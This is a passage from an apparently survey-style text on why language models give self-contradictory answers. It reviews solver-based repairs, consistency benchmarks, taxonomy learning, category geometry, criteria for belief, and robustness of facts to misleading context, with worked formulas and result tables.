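The models in these studies date from 2021 to 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the three experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* provides the closest later evidence. It tested 12 models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on which of two artworks appeared first, which of two people was born first, where two places lie relative to each other on a map, and how two family members are related.

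For dates, the study draws an arrow from the earlier item to the later one in each answer. If the arrows form a loop, the answers contradict each other. The inconsistency score, introduced earlier as the smallest share of answers that must change, becomes:

inconsistency = number of arrows to reverse ÷ number of pairs

The study asks about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "before" contradicts itself once per pair and gets an inconsistency score of 100%. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast for every large case, so the study uses an approximation that may overstate the inconsistency. The table gives results for 20 items of each kind and for a family of 11 people.

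| Model | Artworks | Medieval figures | Recent figures | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4% | 83.7% | 64.4% | 84.3% |

The last column is an error rate rather than a measure of contradiction. The study counted answers that disagreed with the ten relationships given in the prompt, which determine all the others. Some of the errors were plainly contradictory, though. For example, DeepSeek-R1 said the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

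The study tried two repairs. The first puts the items in order, giving priority to the order that most of the answers suggest, and reverses every arrow that points backwards. The second gives each item *i* a position *x*ᵢ on a line, and moves the items to reduce a penalty for each answer that *i* comes before *j*:

penalty = max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

If Ann is at position 2 on the line and Bob is at position 5, the answer "Ann was born before Bob" has no penalty, while "Bob was born before Ann" has a penalty of 4. The repaired answers are always consistent because an order based on positions on a line can't form a loop.

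Whether the corrected answers are true depends on the original answers. When the researchers reversed a small random share of the true relations between US states, the second method recovered almost all of them. As the share rose towards 30%, errors in the result grew roughly in proportion. The first method turned GPT-4o's answers into a recognisable map of the United States. It turned Qwen2-7B's answers into a map that was just as consistent but close to random.

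Fine-tuning the models on the relevant facts was not an adequate substitute. After training on dates and coordinates, Qwen2-7B recalled more of them correctly, but its inconsistency rose by 9 to 23 points. Llama-3-8B also learned many of the facts, and its inconsistency rose or fell by at most about three points.

### When correction improves accuracy

A solver combines several pieces of evidence about the same fact, much as a vote does. Suppose that three answers bear equally on one fact, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability:

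p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each answer is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time. At 60% the majority reaches 65%, but at 40% it falls to 35%. If all three answers share the same error, combining them doesn't help. This fits the US map experiment, where the researchers scattered the errors at random. It also fits Gu and colleagues' finding that correction most increased the number of diagrams that were at least 60% to 80% correct. They attribute this to those diagrams having enough correct information and room for improvement.

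A model's errors are often related. Entailer correctly rejected the statement that river deltas always provide fresh water, but it gave high confidence to two false statements that together imply it: that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir, and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water. The solver changed the correct answer to match the two mistakes. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, false beliefs of this kind contributed to about 30% of the failures. Missing rules contributed to another 30%, and bad rules to about 10%.

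Confidence also has to mean something, and its scale matters. BeliefBank uses confidence directly, so two answers at 0.50, which are no better than guesses, cost as much to change as a single answer with a confidence of 1. ConCoRD uses the odds, which makes the cost of changing an answer with probability *p*:

cost = log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, this is 0 at a confidence of 0.50, 2.2 at 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99, so the solver can change a guess without penalty. REFLEX similarly rescales confidence, turning 0.50 into 0.01, 0.90 into 0.41 and 0.99 into 0.91. None of these formulas helps if a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

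A solver could give different corrections depending on how a researcher reads the model's confidences. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability of each of 480 statements and of its negation, which should add up to 1. The statements concerned whether one sentence follows from another and what medical studies had found. When the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, the sums were off by 0.29 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. It was no more coherent where it was more confident. When it wrote out a probability instead, the sums were off by 0.12 on average. These results may not apply to every current model, since the paper also cites a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the same rule almost perfectly.

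Even with sound rules and newer models, removing contradictions doesn't guarantee more correct answers. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b a set of premises and several related questions. A solver identified conflicting answers, and the model revised them. The share of question sets with no contradictions rose from 0.56 to 0.94, but accuracy on individual questions changed little. The prompts stated all the premises, so the experiment tested reasoning rather than common sense, but it shows that the pattern in REFLEX's results also appears in newer models.

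### Yes-or-no answers and degrees

A MaxSAT solver returns true or false for each statement, which loses most of what makes plausibility a matter of degree. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, keep the probabilities and calculate how likely a rule is to hold. If a model gives a 0.9 chance that a swallow is a bird and a 0.4 chance that it has wings, the rule "if it is a bird, it has wings" fails only when the first statement is true and the second false. Treating the two as independent, its probability is:

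P(rule holds) = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46

That is worse than chance, because the rule would hold three-quarters of the time if each statement had a probability of 0.5. Richardson and colleagues found that current pretrained models did poorly on rules about negation, mutual exclusion and paraphrase, and that larger models satisfied some of the rules less often than smaller ones. Their method measures the inconsistency in graded judgments but does not repair it.

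### Costs and scaling

Solving the constraints is fast at the sizes tested so far. REFLEX's solver takes less than a millisecond per question. Collecting the answers takes far longer, because a typical question leads to about 600 statements and rules, and each call to the model takes about two seconds. Running the calls one after another would take 20 minutes. Kassner and colleagues estimate about 10 seconds if all the calls at each level run at the same time.

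The number of questions also grows quickly when a method compares every pair of items. An object with seven parts has 42 ordered pairs of parts, so asking about 14 possible relations for each pair takes 588 questions. An object with 14 parts takes 2,548. Applying the same approach to all of WordNet would be impractical, so researchers would have to choose which categories and properties to check together. A poor choice can leave out an answer that would have exposed a mistake.

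*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learn from BeliefBank's rules during fine-tuning and need no solver afterwards. When trained on some of the facts, they are more consistent and accurate than ConCoRD. But training fixes the rules in the model's parameters, whereas someone using a solver can delete a bad rule and run the solver again.

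## What consistent answers show about what a model has learned

A solver that changes "a dentist doesn't breathe" to "a dentist breathes" uses a rule that someone supplied, and the model may have learned nothing like it. *Latent Taxonomies*, which added an invented taxonomy to models' training text, tests more directly what a model can learn.

### A taxonomy hidden in the training text

The researchers invented eight entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and placed them in a tree that splits in two at each of three levels. Each branching point has two properties that every entity below it shares, so siblings such as bisder and ruper share six properties, while the most distant entities share two. A typical training sentence is "It is known that bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence names a category, so a model can learn the tree only from the overlap in properties.

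The models came from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers released versions from partway through training. The researchers resumed the original training and, for 5,000 steps, used 4 of the 32 passages in each batch for the invented facts. The invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the text.

One entity, here bisder, also has a probe property that the training text gives to nothing else, such as "chubbles bragely". Its sibling ruper is the target. Each of the six other entities has a control property of its own, with the same verb and a different adverb, such as "chubbles rourly". If the model has learned the categories, it should expect ruper to share bisder's special property more than it expects ruper to share anyone else's:

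induction advantage = average over sentence templates of [log P(probe property | target) − average over the control properties of log P(control property | target)]

If a model gives "bragely" a probability of 0.02 after "ruper chubbles" and gives each of the six control adverbs 0.005, the advantage is the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. A model that ignored the categories would have an advantage of around 0.

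In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the property spread to the sibling more than to entities in other categories, although it remained most probable for bisder itself. The difference disappeared when the researchers left the shared properties out of training, so those properties must have caused it. Ten of the twelve sentence templates in the test were new to the models. Pythia 160M showed the same pattern with much larger batches, in which the invented facts made up only about 0.1% of the text.

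The researchers then grouped the entities by how similar their activations were. The resulting tree matched the hidden tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly for Pythia 160M. Neither model's activations had matched it before the invented facts were added. The grouping method always returns a balanced tree, which makes the task easier. But eight entities can form 315 different balanced trees, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck.

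When the amount of invented text stayed the same, the induction advantage tended to shrink with model size across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion. The larger Pythia models also memorised the facts faster. The researchers suggest that a model gains less from grouping the entities if it can quickly store every fact separately. Longer training on ordinary text beforehand generally strengthened induction.

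A smaller advantage isn't necessarily a fault, though. In the training text, only bisder chubbles bragely, and each entity in the other categories also has properties unique to it. A model that gave ruper no extra chance of sharing bisder's property would be consistent with that text. The models compared also differ in learning rate as well as size, because each kept the rate from its original training. Developers normally train larger models on more data, so the result may not apply to how the largest models are trained.

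The learned grouping was fragile. Once the invented facts stopped appearing in the training data, both the facts and the tendency to generalise from them faded within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead trained a model on a second tree that regrouped the same entities, it gradually lost the first tree and learned the second less well than a model that had never seen the first.

The researchers also trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone, then introduced the probe and control properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended bisder's new property to its sibling more than they extended the other properties, although nothing in the prompt connected the two. When the prompt instead listed properties that implied a different grouping from the one learned in training, the models came to follow the prompt as the number of examples grew.

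These experiments show that a model can learn categories and generalise along them just by predicting the next word. But they used a perfectly regular tree of eight entities, which is far smaller and more regular than WordNet. The tree has no exceptions, so the experiments can't show whether a model would learn that birds fly but penguins don't. They also test only whether a property spreads from one sibling to another, not whether it passes down from "person" to "dentist". The facts appeared in every batch because the models had failed to memorise them in preliminary runs with less repetition.

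### Categories as directions

For real categories, researchers can look for a similar structure in trained models. In its last step, a language model compares its activations with a fixed list of numbers for each token, called an unembedding vector. A closer match makes the token more probable. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used these vectors to estimate one vector for each category, such as "animal" or "bird".

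They argue that what distinguishes birds from other animals should be at right angles to what makes something an animal:

(vector for bird − vector for animal) · vector for animal = 0

Suppose that each vector has two numbers, with "animal" at (1, 0), "bird" at (1, 2) and "fish" at (1, −2). The difference between bird and animal is (0, 2), and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0. Bird and fish both have a dot product of 1 with "animal", so moving from one to the other changes the kind of animal without making it any less of an animal. Park and colleagues also predicted that a set of alternative categories would form a simplex, which is a triangle for three points and a tetrahedron for four. They reported that both predictions held for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

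A reply titled *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis on groups that should not have this structure, including a random group containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The random groups also gave right angles and simplices, and so did joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. The reply attributes this to the large number of dimensions. Each vector in Gemma 2B has 2,048 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two random vectors of that many dimensions is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, where 0 means a right angle.

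That can't fully explain why a parent's vector is at a right angle to the child's vector minus the parent's. If the two vectors were unrelated and equally long, the angle would be about 135 degrees. But the vector for "animal" comes partly from the same words as the vector for "bird", because birds are animals. This overlap may produce the right angle for any group of words inside a larger group, even if the groups make no sense. Right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a particular hierarchy.

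The analysis also covers only part of the network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that unembedding vectors don't change with the sentence, and that the analysis can't handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". The paper instead uses a learned transformation that maps the activations for a specific concept at one layer to those for the general concept at a later layer. For example, it maps from "Tokyo" to "Japan" after the words "Tokyo is part of".

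### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Hierarchies can appear in a model's vectors simply because related words occur near each other. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, work this out for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on its neighbours in text. They measure how much more often words *i* and *j* occur together than chance would predict:

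M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ [(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)/2]

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding both words close together, and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if they were unrelated. On average, M falls roughly exponentially as the number of WordNet links between the words increases. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is:

M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × number of links)

Birds and fish are two links apart, through "animal", which gives 0.166. Birds and trees are four links apart, through "organism", which gives 0.014.

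Nava and Wyart prove that, for a regular tree, any positive curve that keeps falling makes the broad divisions stand out more than the fine ones. A simplified calculation with just flower, tree, bird and fish shows why. Each word has an M of 1.967 with itself. To see how strongly the data separate plants from animals, give the plants +1 and the animals −1, and add up the values for "flower":

1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105

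The division between flowers and trees assigns +1 to "flower", −1 to "tree" and 0 to the animals, which gives a sum of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. These sums are eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation between the words lies along each division. The division between plants and animals accounts for more of the variation than the one between flowers and trees.

The same coarse-to-fine order appeared in word2vec vectors for many small WordNet trees and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. In both cases, the match with the theory was much closer than it was after the researchers shuffled the words. Vectors built only from the fitted curve also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and children. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

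Their theory covers word2vec, not language model training, and they excluded words with several senses. But it removes one reason to treat the geometry as a sign of deeper understanding. A model may still use the structure, whatever its origin. In *Latent Taxonomies*, models also learned to group invented entities by picking up patterns in text, and they then used that grouping to extend new properties. For real categories, the closest test of whether models use the structure swapped activations between prompts about robins and orchids. The results suggested that models rely on a mixture of category membership and similarity.

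### Four criteria for belief

Whether such a structure counts as a belief depends on how we define belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation inside a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on subjects where the model should have learned the answer. On this view, it is worth attributing beliefs to a model partly because true beliefs would help explain why it performs well. But a probe can also score well by detecting something that only coincides with truth in its test sentences. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40%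 and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly".

Coherence means that the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic and probability, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Researchers can test this without knowing which beliefs are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak to show that a model represents the truth, because the test doesn't check beliefs against facts, and a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass it equally well.

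Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement for practical reasons, because a method that works across subjects could reveal what a model believes even where nobody knows the right answer. They cite weak evidence against uniformity. The direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negative statements.

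A model uses a representation if that representation helps determine what the model writes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false and ask again. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Tests like this are hard to apply generally because a belief's effect on the output depends on what else the model is doing.

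The working definition of belief, a judgment that a model gives stably and uses in related judgments, corresponds to the criteria of coherence and use but leaves out accuracy, so a false judgment can count as a belief. A solver's corrections satisfy none of the four criteria, because the criteria apply to representations inside the model and the solver changes only the final answers.

### Coherence that a model learns

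Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, argue that a language model can become coherent without outside help. They exclude systems that pair a model with a rule-enforcing module, because their designers built the rationality in. By that standard, the improvement from BeliefBank's solver is not evidence for or against a model's own ability to reason.

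They trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that only describes the order of 200 items. For example, "aRb" means that a comes before b, and "aSb" means that it comes after. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each model's training text. Every author was consistent, but the authors partly disagreed with each other. The researchers measured a model's degree of belief by hiding the middle letter:

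belief(aRb) = P(the hidden letter is R | a, hidden letter, b)

The models were inconsistent even though every text was consistent, and some failed more than 15% of the checks on chains such as "a before b, b before c, so a before c". *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* explains this as a problem of voting. Suppose one author ranks the items a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. Two of the three authors put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that follows the majority on each sentence ends up with a loop that no author believed. This explanation suits disputed subjects better than commonsense facts such as "dentists breathe", on which authors agree.

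Betz and Richardson tried to make their models more coherent by training each one on its own writing. Each model continued from sentences it had high confidence in, and the researchers trained it on the sentences from its most confident continuations, mixed with some of the original text. After 300 rounds, the models broke fewer of the rules of logic and probability. The researchers then introduced a fact that contradicted what the writers of the original text had agreed on. The models learned it and adjusted related beliefs while staying about as coherent as before. Without continued training on their own writing, they became much less coherent.

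Some of the measured failures are not strictly incoherent. The check on chains requires:

belief(a before c) ≥ belief(a before b) × belief(b before c)

Under Betz and Richardson's rule, if a model gives the two premises 0.6 each, it must give the conclusion at least 0.36. Probability theory requires only 0.2, because both premises could be true together as little as 20% of the time. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their rule adds a constraint beyond those of probability theory.

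The experiment shows that training on text alone can produce a good deal of coherence, at least in a very simple language. It doesn't show that the resulting beliefs are true, since a model that trains on its own strongest beliefs could settle on a consistent order that is wrong. Betz and Richardson describe their models as "noisy Bayesian agents" at most, and note that natural language adds complications such as synonyms and words with several meanings. A chatbot trained on the whole web might not respond in the same way.

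### Correct definitions and failed applications

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Examiners rely on such patterns because they can ask only a few questions about each subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a keystone as a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would answer all correctly. A keystone is a valid test for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. The paper calls a model's understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages of that name, if the model passes the keystone but still misapplies the concept.

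Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under given constraints and at editing one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. With two possible answers, this means they were wrong about 28% of the time.

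Another test checked for contradictions by having a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then judge in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the same kind of scale, which means its two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, or about 2%.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that misunderstanding alone can cause such failures. This model almost always agreed with itself about its own examples, yet after defining a concept correctly, it failed 39% of the time when producing examples and 52% when editing them. It may have consistently applied a wrong idea of the concept. The tasks differed, so this is only a possible reading, but it shows why agreement between a model's answers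 is poor evidence that it understands the concept.

A model that was consistent on one test was not always consistent on another. OpenAI's o3-mini gave inconsistent judgments about its examples in under 2% of cases. But when it wrote both correct and deliberately wrong answers to its own related questions and then graded them, it gave an unexpected grade about 33% of the time.

The argument holds only if people who can define a concept apply it much better than the models do. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes such people would not make, rather than with human scores on the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as recognising psychological biases in online forum posts, may be hard for people too. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe current chatbots. Qin and colleagues found a similar gap for categories, between classifying a dog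 as a mammal and using that fact.

### Facts with well-known neighbours

A model that gives the same correct answer every time may still change it under slight pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

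They then tested whether knowledge of related facts predicts which answers survive. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time and, for each one, about eight neighbours, such as facts that it presupposes or implies. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean for the *m* neighbours:

score = p(main fact) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m)

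Suppose a model always gets the main fact right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time. Its score is the fourth root of 0.09, or 0.55, although the ordinary average for the neighbours is 0.75. A single neighbour that the model always gets wrong reduces the score to zero.

The misleading context came either from other supposed AI agents, which gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate, or from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table covers only facts that the models originally answered correctly every time. It compares the 35% with the lowest neighbour scores and the 35% with the highest, and shows the percentage of accuracy each group lost.

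| Model | Other agents, low score | Other agents, high score | Documents, low score | Documents, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Misleading context reduced accuracy clearly less for answers with well-known neighbours than for other answers, in all four models and under both kinds of pressure. Even so, the answers with well-known neighbours lost 11% to 19% of their accuracy. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap between the two groups showed no clear trend with size.

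Despite its name, the "neighbor-consistency" score measures whether a model's answers about neighbouring facts are correct, not whether they agree with each other. A model whose answers about a subject were consistent but false would score badly. The comparison also doesn't show that knowing the neighbouring facts makes a model's answer about the main fact harder to change. Training data usually contains more text about famous subjects, which could both improve the answers about neighbouring facts and make the main answer more stable.

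Xu and colleagues also tried to produce this stability through training. They taught Qwen2.5-32B a set of 100 facts that were new to it, then trained it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. Its accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But it was trained to keep its answer unchanged whether that text contained related facts or unrelated material, so it may have learned to ignore context without connecting the facts to each other.

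Stability isn't always desirable, because a model that ignores misleading text may also ignore a correction. In *Latent Taxonomies*, it was useful that a prompt could replace an outdated grouping. Xu and colleagues left taxonomies out of their neighbouring facts, so their study doesn't show whether a model that knows a dentist's whole category chain would be less likely to abandon the judgment that dentists breathe.

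### Three claims about a remedy

A method that reduces inconsistency can be evidence that the whole system answers consistently, that the model can use structure someone supplies, or that the model already had that structure.

To show that a whole system (the model and any taxonomy, prompt or solver around it) answers consistently, researchers need to test it on rules that the remedy did not impose and check its accuracy against independent labels. By that standard, ConceptMax's better agreement with human ratings counts as evidence, but its perfect Local Extremum Rate does not. Someone who only wants reliable answers from an insurance chatbot may need to know only that the whole system is consistent, not whether the consistency comes from the model or from a rule.

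A test of whether a model can use supplied structure needs a question whose answer isn't in the prompt. A model that repeats "every surgeon is a medical specialist" from its prompt may only be copying. A better prompt could state that a wug is a dentist and that every dentist is a person, and then ask whether a wug breathes. The answer should change if the prompt instead makes the wug a kind of armrest, but irrelevant links of the same length should not change it. The regrouping experiment in *Latent Taxonomies* meets the most important of these conditions, because the models' predictions changed with the grouping in the prompt.

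Showing that a model had already learned the structure is harder, because the method used to make its answers consistent may have supplied it. The test must use a new property and leave the category links out of both the prompt and any added training. *Latent Taxonomies* comes close to an ideal case. The prompt stated a new property of bisder without mentioning bisder's connection to ruper, so the models could have learned that connection only from their earlier training. The invented property "daxable" serves the same purpose for real categories, although a model can give many of the same answers by relying on similarity instead of category membership.

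A method that makes a model's answers more consistent can provide indirect evidence that the model had already learned the relevant links. If a few solved examples about birds lead a model to answer consistently about garden tools, the examples can't have taught it which things are garden tools. They probably helped it apply links it already had. Fine-tuning on a list of garden tools wouldn't support this conclusion, because the list could have taught the model those links.

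A researcher could tell a model only that people are "daxable", a made-up property, and ask whether dentists and armrests are daxable. The researcher could then alter the activations that seem to represent "a dentist is a person". If the model relied on category membership, its answer about dentists should change while its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
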